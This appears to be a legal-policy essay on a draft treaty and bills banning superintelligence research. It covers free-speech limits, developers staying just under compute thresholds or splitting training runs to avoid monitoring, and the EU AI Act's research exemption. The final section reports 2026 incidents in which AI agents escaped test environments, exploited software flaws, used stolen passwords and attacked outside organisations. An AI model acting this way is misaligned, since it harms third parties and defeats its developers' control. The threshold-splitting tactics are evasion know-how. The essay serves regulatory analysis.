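Suppose a student invents and publishes a more efficient optimiser, the part of a training program that calculates how to adjust each weight. The treaty names optimisers in its definition of the methods used to create advanced models. The student would not need a large laboratory. The experiments for AdamW, a popular optimiser on Barnett's list, took about 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP, which eight H100s at half their top speed could do in about 75 minutes.

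If her optimiser cuts the cost of training by 30%, few people would call the saving dramatic, and the article probably doesn't restrict it. But three such savings together cut the cost by almost two-thirds, which is about a year of ordinary progress. If most of that progress comes from modest improvements like hers, a division that judged each paper alone would allow most of it, while one that considered the combined effect would have to restrict almost the whole field. The treaty's list of approved training techniques is a second safeguard, because no legal developer could use her optimiser on a large model unless it was on the list. Somebody with a hidden cluster could still use it, though, and she can't undo the paper's publication.

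Drug discovery research can stop being application-specific without anyone intending it. A company might train a model to plan the synthesis of new medicines and find that the training method also makes the model better at logic and programming. The exemption for applied work depends on the effect of the research, so the company's medical purpose would not protect it. The treaty requires each government to set up a secure way to report and contain accidental discoveries, which suits this case well. But like the summary of the Sanders and Casar bill, the treaty includes no protection for a company that comes forward, which gives the company a reason never to test the model's general reasoning. A sensible rule would class the method as controlled, so that the medical work could continue, and require review of any paper about the method before publication. Scher includes such reviews in his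 list of possible checks.

Safety research is harder to classify because the treaty depends on it. A team might train models to notice and correct their own mistakes, hoping to make them more honest, but a model that makes fewer mistakes at each step is also far better at long tasks. Article VIII has no exemption for safety research. The technical body may authorise larger training runs for safety evaluations, but that authority does not cover developing new methods. Prohibiting the team's work could delay the alignment research that governments would want before ending the halt, while exempting everything called safety research would encourage developers to mislabel capability research. Controlled status is again the best available answer, but the article does not require reviewers to consider the gain in safety.

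A pure mathematician might prove a theorem about large tables of numbers that an engineer uses three years later to make training much cheaper. The theorem would then have advanced AI in a way nobody could have predicted. The most reasonable reading of the article is that it restricts the engineer's work and not the mathematician's, since a law that covered unforeseeable uses would make all of mathematics legally risky.

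Sometimes, though, researchers can foresee how a result will be used. Early in the Second World War, physicists outside Germany withheld a measurement of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons, which indicated that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German physicists got the same measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of, according to a history that Mark and Scher quote. The measurement was ordinary physics, but the people who withheld it knew it would be useful for building reactors. A mathematician who found a much faster way to multiply large matrices today would also know that it could be used to train AI, because training consists mostly of such multiplications.

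### Conduct, speech and code

To apply Article VIII in the United States, Congress would need to pass a law that satisfies the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech. Signing a treaty would not remove that requirement, because the Supreme Court refused in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) to let an international agreement override constitutional rights.

A training run is conduct because it consists of running chips to produce a file. Governments can generally ban dangerous conduct even if people could learn from it. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), Judge Krause, writing for the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, borrowed a scholar's example: robbing a bank is a very instructive way to teach bank robbery, but nobody has a free-speech right to do it. Papers and lectures about a training run are speech. The status of code is disputed because a program both explains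 a method to people who can read it and makes a computer carry it out.

Two of the leading cases on code concern professors who wanted to publish encryption programs. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), the government required a licence before publication. The Ninth Circuit decided that source code, the human-readable form of a program, was expressive as cryptographers used it, because they relied on it to state ideas precisely and check each other's work. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case but never did, so the decision is not binding precedent.

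In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit went further and held that the First Amendment protects source code. It compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. But because code also performs functions, the court called for intermediate scrutiny, a test that a restriction can pass if it is substantially related to an important government interest. It sent the case back to the trial court without deciding whether the encryption rules passed.

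The Third Circuit's decision, about files for 3D-printing guns, is less favourable to researchers. Judge Krause rejected the comparison with music because code, unlike a score, can make a purely practical task happen just by existing. The court held that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), a law-journal article, describes the ruling as setting a new five-factor test. Courts must consider what type of code is involved, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, the code's purpose, and what, if anything, it communicates.

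That ruling may not be final. The Third Circuit refused to rehear the case in April (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*), but in August Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers communicative code "without more".

Under the Third Circuit's test, a training program has a good claim to protection when the student publishes it alongside her paper for other programmers to study, but little claim when a company uses it only to start the next training run. Mark and Scher also think that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms but not a model's weights, since nobody discusses billions of numbers one by one. They compare weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, and argue that *Bernstein* left object code unprotected.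 But the *Bernstein* court expressed no opinion on object code, as Krause notes. Their conclusion about weights is still plausible, but it has less support in precedent than they suggest.

### The "born secret" rule

American law already restricts a whole field of knowledge. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making or using nuclear weapons is secret from the moment somebody creates it, even if that person works at home and has never seen a government document. Lawyers call such information "born secret", and it stays secret until the government releases it. Scher and colleagues cite the Act as a precedent for Article VIII of the treaty. The section of the Act at issue in the main court case forbids people to communicate the data when they have reason to believe it will harm the United States or help a foreign nation. Article VIII would also forbid the research itself,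 even if the researcher told nobody about it.

In 1979, the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government asked for an injunction to stop publication. Such an order is a prior restraint, which American courts presume to be unconstitutional. The magazine argued that the information was already public, but the trial judge in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Warren (1979), wrote that the article contained important ideas he could not find elsewhere.

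Warren granted the injunction although he doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide. Building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many scientists, but he thought the article might help a medium-sized country avoid "blind alleys" and build one sooner. He also cited the "disparity of risk" between the two mistakes he could make. Wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously damage free speech, but people could later correct that error, while wrongly allowing publication could contribute to a nuclear war.

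No higher court ruled on his reasoning. According to Mark and Scher, the government abandoned the case after a newspaper published a letter with similar information. The Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on 1 October (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979), and the magazine printed the article in November (Parker, *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, 2009). The injunction had delayed publication by about six months. AI secrets would probably be even harder to keep, because far more people have the skill and equipment to rediscover them.

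### How a research ban might survive in court

A government lawyer would do best to present most of the ban as a restriction on conduct. The Supreme Court has never recognised a general right to run experiments, so Congress could probably prohibit experiments aimed at banned methods. It could also restrict the release of model weights on the ground that they are functional.

To defend a ban on papers and teaching, the government would rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). The Humanitarian Law Project wanted to teach peaceful conflict resolution to two organisations that the United States had designated as terrorist. The Supreme Court accepted that this teaching was speech but upheld the ban on it, without requiring proof that either organisation was about to attack the country. If Congress may ban lessons in peacemaking because of what they could indirectly make possible, it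 arguably may ban lessons in how to build a machine that nobody can control. The government could also cite the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which allows federal agencies to stop inventors from disclosing or even using some of their own inventions.

The government could complete the argument with Warren's reasoning. If a superintelligence could kill everyone, the disparity of risk is at least as great as it was with the hydrogen bomb. The public can also debate AI policy without knowing how the latest optimiser works. The government has better evidence now than in September 2025, when Mark and Scher wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated AI's destructive power. The break-in by OpenAI agents in July 2026 fell far short of a catastrophe, but it showed that AI systems can escape their developers' control.

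### How it might fail

A lawyer for the student would begin with her paper. The ban would apply to it because of its content, so the government would have to pass strict scrutiny by showing that the ban is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. An agency order not to publish would also be a prior restraint. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Two justices in the majority would have required proof of direct, immediate and irreparable harm.

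A paper about an optimiser could hardly meet that test. Other people would have to read it, combine it with other methods and train a dangerous model before it led to any harm. The government could ban that training run instead, which would restrict no speech. Although one of them co-wrote the draft treaty, Mark and Scher find no clear precedent for a prior restraint based on speculative risks, even existential ones.

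The student's lawyer could also distinguish the government's two main cases. *Holder* concerned teaching in coordination with particular foreign groups, and the Court left people free to speak independently on the same subjects. Publishing a paper for anyone to read is much closer to independent speech. *The Progressive* concerned technical details of a weapon whose effects everybody knew, whereas an optimiser can help train a hospital's diagnostic model as easily as a superintelligence. A ban on publishing it would therefore suppress a great deal of harmless science.

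The wording may also be too vague. Krause's court rejected a vagueness claim against New Jersey's gun-file law because a file either can program a printer to make a gun or can't, and a jury can decide which. No comparable test shows whether a paper would "materially advance" towards superintelligence. Courts are also wary of letting officials decide in advance who may speak. According to Mark and Scher, such schemes need clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a court, and the government must justify each refusal. Article VIII provides none of these safeguards, although Congress could add them.

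The government therefore has the better argument about experiments, and probably about weights, but the student has the better argument about papers and lectures. Scher and colleagues suggest that countries could start by restricting the publication and funding of research. In the United States, funding is a good place to start because the government has wide discretion over which research it pays for, but publication is the worst place to start. Congress would have a stronger case if it banned the experiments and restricted publication only for a short list of methods it could show to be dangerous.

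A law like that would let the student publish an optimiser she had developed legally, but it might still slow research a lot. Scher guesses that if the treaty made advanced AI research illegal, effort on it would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. If a ban on experiments had even half that effect, far fewer people would have new methods to publish.

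## Work that stops just short of the limit

Some developers will plan their work to stop just short of any limit legislators set. The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations (FLOP), so it would allow a run of 9.9 × 10^23. If training efficiency improves threefold a year, which is the middle estimate, researchers would make up that 1% difference in about three days. A legislature that fears the larger run therefore has reason to worry about the smaller one, but it would be odd to punish people for obeying the law as written.

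### Telling near-limit work from its neighbours

Near-limit work is planned to stay just inside a legal limit, so one way to recognise it is to ask whether the developer would change its plans if the limit moved. A company that chose 9.9 × 10^23 FLOP because of the ban would train a larger model if the ban began at 2 × 10^24 FLOP. A weather service that needed the same amount of computing for a more detailed map of the Atlantic would not change its plans, because it is close to the limit by accident and may not know the limit exists.

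Evasion means breaking a law and hiding the breach, for instance by using 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP and reporting 9 × 10^23. An attempt can look much more like legal work near the limit. Suppose inspectors stop a training run after 8 × 10^23 FLOP. The run was legal if the developer planned to finish at 9 × 10^23, but it was an attempt at the forbidden act if the developer planned to finish at 2 × 10^24, even though the computation was the same in both cases. The crime of attempt generally requires intent to commit the full offence, so a developer who firmly intends to stop short is not guilty of it, however close the run comes to the limit.

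### Avoidance in tax law

Tax law has the longest history of dealing with people who stay just within a legal limit. Tax evasion, which means not paying a tax that applies and concealing the fact, is a crime almost everywhere. But courts long treated tax avoidance, which means arranging one's affairs so that a tax does not apply, as a right. In 1935 the House of Lords let the Duke of Westminster reduce his tax bill by paying his gardener under a deed of covenant instead of as wages, even though the gardener kept doing the same work.

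Many countries have since adopted general anti-avoidance rules, which let tax authorities ignore arrangements that follow the words of a tax law but defeat its purpose. Britain's rule, from 2013, applies only if gaining a tax advantage was a main purpose of the arrangement and the arrangement was abusive. An arrangement is abusive if nobody could reasonably regard it as a reasonable course of action. The tax authority has to prove this, and it must first consult an independent panel.

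The British rule is a general standard that backs up thousands of specific tax rules, and it works fairly well partly because the consequences are mild. A taxpayer who loses has to pay the tax and, since 2016, a penalty of up to 60% of it, but does not go to prison for the avoidance. An AI law could use a similar rule to treat an artificially divided project as one project, order the developer to stop and impose a fine. A long prison sentence would be much harder to justify under a test of whether conduct can reasonably be considered reasonable.

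### When the splitting itself is the crime

American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. Someone who wants to avoid a report might split $27,000 into three deposits of $9,000. Federal law makes this splitting, called structuring, a crime if its purpose was to avoid the report, even if the money was obtained legally.

*Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) concerned a gambler who owed a casino $160,000. He tried to pay $100,000 of it in cash, but the casino told him it would have to report the payment. He then went to several banks and bought a cashier's cheque at each one, keeping every purchase below the $10,000 reporting threshold. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because prosecutors had not proved he knew it was illegal to split the transactions to avoid a report. Congress removed that requirement within the year, so prosecutors now need to show only that a defendant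 knew about the reporting duty and meant to avoid it.

The offence also shows how an anti-splitting law can harm people who may have done nothing wrong. In 2013 the tax authorities seized about $33,000 from Carole Hinders, who ran a cash-only restaurant in Iowa and regularly made deposits of less than $10,000. They never charged her with a crime and returned the money after more than a year. Congress later restricted such seizures largely to money from illegal sources. A small business can have innocent reasons for frequent small deposits, as can a laboratory for frequent small training runs.

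Still, splitting deposits is a fairly easy case for the law because the bank ends up with the same $27,000 and only the report changes. A developer who trains with 9 × 10^23 FLOP instead of 1.2 × 10^24 usually ends up with a weaker model, and resembles a customer who deposits $9,000 because that is all she has. Dividing the larger run into two halves, with the second starting from the weights the first produced, is closer to structuring because the developer gets much the same model as from a single run.

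### Four legal answers

A legislature can leave work just below the limit unregulated. According to Stan, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) largely does this for models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations. A company could therefore train a model with 9.5 × 10^24 operations during the pause, provided the result was not a superintelligence and had none of the banned precursor traits. This approach is cheap to administer and gives developers clear notice, but the government may learn nothing about the models closest to the limit.

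Alternatively, the law can allow the work but monitor it. The draft treaty would monitor training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Before such a run, the developer's government would have to send the treaty's technical body an estimate of the compute required and give its staff supervised access to all the training code and data. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be on site and approve the run in writing. Scher and colleagues would also let the technical body request copies of the model during training and pause the run if they showed worrying abilities. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, proposed on 4 December 2026, would similarly require independent testing before dangerous systems are used or deployed and ban the most dangerous outright, though its summary does not describe a compute law.

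A law can also include an anti-circumvention clause, which penalises people who get round the law while obeying its literal terms. The clearest example in the AI proposals is in the summary of S. 5493 by Sanders and Casar, which describes penalties for anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the bill's pauses and prohibitions. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison, which the summary compares with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving a company or ending its right to do business. The summary came out three weeks before the bill, so the clause may have changed.

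The summary does not define "circumvent". The word could cover only tricks that leave the forbidden activity intact, such as splitting a single training run between two shell companies, or it might also cover the company that trained with 9.5 × 10^24 to keep working through the pause. American courts tend to resolve real ambiguity in criminal laws in the defendant's favour, so the narrower reading is more likely. Purpose should matter too. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that the bill's penalties extend to reckless violations, but it is hard to see how anyone could recklessly *attempt* to circumvent something.

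Two texts are better models for such a clause because they name the forbidden manoeuvre, so an engineer can tell what to avoid. Under the draft treaty, governments may not "disaggregate, conceal, or otherwise reassign" chips so that a cluster falls below the size that requires monitoring, or rotate small stocks of chips among sites to defeat monitoring. The European Union's Digital Markets Act, which regulates large online platforms, forbids companies from splitting their services to get under its user thresholds.

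Finally, the law can punish preparation, or possession of something that could easily be converted into what the law bans. S. 5493 covers precursor traits that "could lead to" superintelligence, and the sponsors' summary covers systems that someone "can easily" modify. The treaty's first article commits governments not to permit activities that "materially advance" towards superintelligence. Its drafters explain that nobody knows where the point of no return is, and that the treaty has to prevent people from building a superintelligence by accident. This approach catches dangerous work earliest, but it also restricts the largest amount of harmless work, because most useful AI research is preparation for something more capable.

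### The case for regulating the near side

The case for restricting work just below a limit can be set out in four steps:

1. The danger of a model rises gradually with whatever the law measures.
2. A legal limit is a single point on that gradual rise.
3. So a model just below the limit is almost as dangerous as one just above it.
4. If the danger just above the limit justifies a prison sentence, the almost equal danger just below it justifies at least some restriction.

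The second step is true of any numerical limit, but the first is doubtful. If AI can start to improve itself, with each round coming sooner than the last, danger might jump at some level of capability, making a model below that level much safer than one above it. But a legislature that does not know where the jump is would still have to set the limit well below its best guess, as Scher and colleagues did when they chose 10^24 partly to leave a buffer.

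That buffer is a problem for the fourth step. The argument shows that models on the two sides of a line are about equally dangerous, but not how dangerous either is. If the limit includes a generous buffer, both may be fairly safe. The same reasoning could then support a lighter penalty just above the line instead of new duties just below it. The argument is strongest where the limit has no buffer, or where efficiency gains have used it up.

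### The case for leaving it alone

The main counterargument is that people are entitled to rely on a line. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in *Superior Oil Co. v. Mississippi* (1930) that the very meaning of a line in the law is that "you intentionally may go as close to it as you can" without passing it. Congress could have set the limit at 9 × 10^23 FLOP if it wanted to forbid a run of that size.

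This seems to conflict with *Boyce Motor Lines*, but that case concerned a vague standard rather than a number. The Supreme Court thought it fair that people who deliberately go very close to forbidden conduct should bear the risk of crossing into it. The truckers in *Boyce* were subject to the standard "so far as practicable", and nobody could say exactly where it began, whereas a numerical limit is clear. A developer near a compute limit therefore has a stronger claim to be left alone than one who knowingly approaches the unclear boundary of a ban on systems that "match or exceed" people.

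Another objection is that a buffer only creates a new limit for developers to work just below. Suppose a government worries about models just below 10^24 and extends the ban to everything above 5 × 10^23. Developers then move to 4.9 × 10^23, and the argument for regulating work just below the limit applies equally to them. It applies to every later limit too, so it provides no stopping point. If the government halves the limit each time, the seventh halving brings the ban to about 7.8 × 10^21, which is below the level at which the draft treaty would require even a report.

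### Do graded duties solve the problem?

Increasing a developer's duties in steps would partly reduce the incentive to stop just short of a ban. Suppose a ban would cost a developer $100 million in lost profit, and monitoring would cost $20 million. With a ban alone, the developer saves $100 million by staying just under the line. If there is a monitored band below the ban, entering the band costs $20 million and crossing into the banned zone costs another $80 million. The developer has only a mild incentive to stay below the band, but will still try hard to stay under the ban.

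Monitoring helps more by letting inspectors oversee the developers who gather just below the ban. Inspectors can see their code, test their models, and halt a run that goes badly, even below the limit. Regulators can then rely on a judgement about the actual model as well as the computing limit. Developers who want to avoid inspection will instead gather below the threshold where monitoring starts, where they can use only a hundredth as much computing.

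This ends the regress in practice if work below the lowest threshold is safe enough to ignore. Scher and colleagues think it is for now, since models trained with about 10^22 FLOP have so far appeared innocuous. But if the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, then in about four years an unmonitored developer could use 10^22 FLOP to match what now takes 10^24, unless the treaty's research restrictions slowed that progress or its members lowered the thresholds.

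Grading also fails if the milder duties aren't mild. Under the treaty, a company that wanted to train with 2 × 10^22 FLOP would have to open its code and data to inspectors from two rival governments, either of which could refuse permission. Many companies would regard that as close to a ban and stay below 10^22. The treaty would then have moved the sharp increase in restrictions down to 10^22 instead of making it gradual. A more gradual scheme might require only a brief notification at 10^22 and reserve on-site inspections for runs above 10^23.

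### Three developers under the four answers

We can use the treaty's thresholds to compare the four answers. The treaty requires monitoring above 10^22 FLOP, bans new training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and bans further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP.

A university trains a small translation model with 8 × 10^21 FLOP, below the monitored band. A start-up trains a general-purpose model with 9 × 10^23 FLOP, 90% of the banned amount. A software company downloads a model trained before the treaty with 3 × 10^24 FLOP and trains it further in 20 rounds of 9 × 10^21 FLOP each. Each round is too small to require monitoring, but together they total 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly twice the limit on further training. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster the treaty leaves unmonitored, could complete all the rounds in about nine months at half their top speed.

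| Legal answer | University | Start-up | Upgrader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it free | Free | Free | Free unless the rounds count together |
| Allow it under watch | Free | Needs approval and monitoring | Free if each round counts alone |
| Punish circumvention | Free | Probably free | Guilty if it split the upgrade to escape the limits |
| Punish preparation or convertibility | Almost certainly free | At risk | At risk from the planning stage |

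Leaving near-limit work unregulated suits the university but gives the government no information about the other two. Monitoring works well for the start-up, because inspectors can check that the run stops at 9 × 10^23 and that the finished model is no more dangerous than expected. But without a rule that counts steps together, the upgrader never appears on any register, and its model may well be the most capable of the three.

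An anti-circumvention clause has the opposite strengths. It can catch the upgrader if documents show that the company planned a single upgrade and divided it to avoid attention. It does little about the start-up, which kept its run small and accepted a weaker model. A start-up is harder to judge if it used its best engineers to make a 9 × 10^23 model as powerful as a 3 × 10^24 one. It kept the danger and changed only the measured quantity, much as the gambler did with his cheques, but companies also make training more efficient to save money, and a court could hardly call that a crime. The draft treaty handles this with its list of approved techniques, which seems better than a circumvention offence.

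The preparation approach is awkward for the start-up because a run that is 11% larger would have broken the law. If "easily convertible" meant that a little more training would push a model over the compute limit, every model near the limit would be illegal, and the real limit would be lower and unspecified. Convertibility makes more sense in a capability ban, where the test is whether an easy modification would give the start-up's model a forbidden ability. The answer could be no even at 99% of the compute limit.

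### When small steps should be added together

If the rounds are counted together, the upgrader needs approval starting in round two, when the total reaches 1.8 × 10^22, and breaks the ban in round 12, at 1.08 × 10^23. The treaty's articles on definitions and training limits don't say whether successive runs on the same model are counted together. Its rule against splitting applies to chips, and the upgrader never owned more chips than it was allowed.

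American tax courts already treat formally separate steps as one under the step transaction doctrine. A court may apply any of three tests, asking whether the taxpayer was committed to the later steps when taking the first, whether all the steps belonged to one plan for reaching a particular result, or whether the steps would have been pointless without each other. Only the single-plan test clearly covers the upgrader, because no contract obliged it to continue after the first round and each round probably made the model somewhat better on its own.

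A simpler rule would add up all further training on the same chain of weights, whatever the developer's purpose. This avoids arguments about plans but can cover too much. A hospital that updated its model every week with 2 × 10^20 FLOP would pass the 10^23 limit in its tenth year. Counting only the last 12 months would reduce its total to about 10^22, which at most would require monitoring. But a one-year window would let a patient developer add just under 10^23 FLOP every year. Regular capability tests on any model with a long history of upgrades would close some of that gap.

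Lawmakers must also decide whose steps count. Casper and colleagues define a developer to include several legal entities in a formal partnership, so that companies cannot stay under a threshold by passing a half-trained model from one to another. This definition depends on an agreement, so if one company publishes a partly trained model and a stranger continues the work, their steps remain separate. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have dealt with some of these cases by setting a separate, lower threshold for further training of an already covered model.

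A criminal law should probably count training differently when deciding whether a model is illegal and whether a developer is guilty. The model's status can depend on all the training it has ever had, because its danger does not depend on who did the training. A developer's guilt should depend on the training she did, arranged or knew about. The last company to train a model could then be ordered to hand it over if it had become illegal, without the company's developers going to prison for what strangers had done earlier.

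### Do developers really gather below thresholds?

The best evidence that people stop just short of a legal limit comes from outside AI. Many French labour laws take effect when a firm reaches 50 employees, including duties to set up a works council and to follow a more elaborate procedure for large layoffs. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) measured the effect of these laws in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, using data on the population of French firms from 1995 to 2007.

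Their method relies on the number of firms normally falling smoothly as size increases, in a pattern close to a power law. With an exponent of about 2, firms with 49 employees should outnumber firms with 50 by about 4%, but the French data had more than twice as many. The economists also found fewer large firms than they would expect from the curve for small ones. From that shortfall they estimated that the laws cost firms about as much as a 2.3% tax on labour. Because French wages adjust slowly, they put the total loss at about 3.4% of national income.

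Some of the clustering may be evasion. *L'impact des seuils de 10, 20 et 50 salariés* (Ceci-Renaud and Chevalier, 2010) found a much smaller cluster of firms at 49 employees in payroll records than in tax returns. The two sources count part-time and temporary workers differently, which may explain part of the gap, but some firms probably had more workers than they declared. A regulator who sees many reports of 9.9 × 10^23 FLOP should likewise suspect that some of the true figures are higher.

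No comparable study seems to have shown AI developers clustering just below a limit, and one would be hard to do. About 30 public models exceeded the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by April 2025, far too few to draw a smooth curve, and outsiders often have to guess how much computing a model used. An error of a factor of two would hide any cluster. By Scher and colleagues' figures, DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24 FLOP) were both below the EU threshold, but companies have plenty of reasons to train a cheap model besides avoiding a legal limit.

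The chip industry is a clearer case. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that combined high processing power with a data-transfer rate of at least 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's A100 had exactly that rate, and within about a month Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which was nearly the same chip with the rate cut to 400. It later made the H800 on the same principle, and DeepSeek used 2,048 of those to train DeepSeek-V3. The government dropped the transfer-rate test a year after introducing it, which brought both chips under the restrictions, and Nvidia designed another chip for the new rules. This is only one company, but its conduct shows that engineers in this industry can redesign a product around a threshold faster than a government can revise the threshold.

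### Asking for permission first

Honest developers working near a limit mainly need to know whether their plans are legal. An advance ruling gives them an official answer about a particular plan before they carry it out. The US tax authority issues such rulings to taxpayers for a fee and is generally bound by them if the taxpayer described the facts fully, though nobody else may rely on them. A safe harbour lists conditions in advance, and anyone who meets them is treated as complying with the law without having to request a ruling.

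Advance rulings also exist in criminal law. Under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which forbids bribing foreign officials, a company can describe a planned deal to the Justice Department and get an opinion within 30 days of a complete request. A favourable opinion creates a presumption that the deal is legal. But the department has issued fewer than a hundred opinions since 1980, presumably because few companies want to tell prosecutors about plans that might be illegal. An AI law could encourage more requests by barring prosecutors from using them as evidence and by having a separate office answer them.

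Courts would give developers some protection even if the law did not. In *Cox v. Louisiana* (1965), police allowed civil rights demonstrators to gather across the street from a courthouse, about 100 feet from its steps, and the state convicted their leader of demonstrating "near" a courthouse. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction because officials had in effect told him that the place was far enough away. A developer whose plan an official had approved could make the same argument, but it is better to put the protection in the statute so that developers don't have to win it on appeal.

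The current proposals provide for some review in advance. S. 5493 would have the new department see companies' plans beforehand, but none of the published descriptions, including Roll Call's, says that approval of a plan would protect a company from prosecution for the result. The draft treaty would let the technical body approve a set of small changes before a run begins, so engineers wouldn't have to stop and ask each time. It could also give activities such as medical technology a presumption of approval within the monitored band.

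An advance ruling is most reliable for a compute limit, because the developer can state the planned number of operations. Under a capability ban, the official has to rule on a model that doesn't exist yet, so the ruling can cover only the plan. The developer therefore needs protection if the model turns out to be more capable than expected. A safe harbour could protect a developer who tests the model at agreed points, stops if it passes a warning score, and reports the result at once. The protection should last until the approved run ends, even if the government lowers the limit, unless an official orders the run to stop. A developer ordered to stop would lose the model but would not have committed a crime.

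## Unreleased models and the research exemption

A developer can also stay within a law by never selling the model. Many AI laws apply only once a company puts a product on the market, so the company can train a model, test it and use it every day before it has any legal duties. Lawmakers writing a ban therefore need to specify when it starts to apply as well as what it forbids.

When a law should start to apply depends on where the danger is. A toy-safety law can start at the point of sale, because a badly made doll can't choke a child while it is still with its designer. An explosives law has to start in the workshop, because explosives can go off there. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice is more like the doll, but an AI that breaks out of its test environment or designs its own successor can do harm without any customers.

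### Use inside the company

*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) uses "internal deployment" to mean that a company develops an AI model or system and makes it available for its own use. Staff might use it for legal work, hiring or AI research. Some models go on sale later, while others never leave the company. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, so a law that applied only from release would not have covered the model during that time.

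Internal deployment differs from testing because the company relies on the model's output. In practice, the two overlap. Engineers might let a new model fix bugs for a week to see how good it is, and then keep the fixes. If a law exempted testing but not use, companies would have a reason to describe their internal use as testing. One way to separate them is to ask whether the company keeps the model's output for any purpose other than judging the model. The week of bug fixing would count as use because the engineers kept the fixes.

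### The AI Act's two exemptions

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) regulates AI but doesn't ban research. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A model that a university trains only to study how neural networks learn would qualify, but a company's model used for both research and drafting contracts would not.

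The research exemption in Article 2(6) is hard to apply to a model that a company builds only to do AI research, because the company wants that research to improve its products. *Recital 25* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) treats "product-oriented" research separately from scientific research and exempts it only until release. The model therefore probably falls outside Article 2(6). The company could still argue that research is the model's sole purpose, and recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, guide judges but can't override its articles.

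Article 2(8) is broader, exempting "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model before anyone places it on the market or puts it into service. A system is a working product, such as a coding assistant, and the model is the trained network inside it. Placing on the market means first supplying the system or model in the EU as part of a business, even for free. Putting into service includes a developer's own use in the EU, but the Act defines that phrase only for AI systems.

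The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines this as temporarily trying out a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that it meets the Act's requirements. Read literally, the Act denies the exemption to a careful hospital trial of software that sorts emergency patients but keeps it for a sealed test in which an agent breaks into a stranger's server, because nobody intended to try the agent there.

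Legislators presumably did not want this. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July but kept the exemption. By September, lawmakers and lawyers were debating whether to update the exemption for models that escape from tests, according to MLex (2026).

### Duties that begin before release

Other parts of the Act make sense only if some duties begin before a model is released. The two-week deadline for notifying the Commission about a model above the 10^25 threshold can pass before the model is ready to sell. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks from developing the models, as well as from selling and using them.

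The Commission's 2025 guidelines go further by treating a model's life as starting with its large pre-training run and counting the developer's later versions as the same model. The Commission told Soares, as reported in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026), that risk duties apply throughout that life, until the model is retired.

These duties are hard to reconcile with an exemption for "any" development activity. A Commission question-and-answer paper, which Lexis+ summarises, accepts that some duties relate to the development stage. It is discussing models that developers intend to sell. For those models, the duties and the exemption are fairly consistent, since a company can experiment freely but has to follow safety rules when it prepares a product.

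Duties that depend on intentions are hard to enforce because intentions change. A company could train a model for four months with no plan to sell it, then decide in the fifth that it would make a good product. An inspector who visited in the third month would have to establish what the managers were planning, which would remove much of the advantage of using a compute threshold.

### The escapes of 2026

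In May 2026, OpenAI models got out of a testing environment and interacted with RubyGems, an online library of code for the Ruby programming language. According to Soares, EU officials have since admitted that OpenAI did not file a report that the AI Act required.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July was more serious. Five days after the platform announced it, OpenAI revealed that its agents were responsible. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that the agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased one, during an internal evaluation. They exploited previously unknown software flaws and used stolen passwords, according to Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models Gone Rogue*. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) points out that OpenAI's later technical report gave the broadest confirmed role to an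 "internal-only research model". A law that applies only after release would therefore not have covered that model.

Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that a Claude model had reached the internet and attacked three outside organisations. In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test. According to Soares, the model guessed credentials that it believed were part of the exercise.

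By 31 July the Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. It gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. In late August it confirmed sending its first formal requests for information, which went to more than 30 developers, according to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026).

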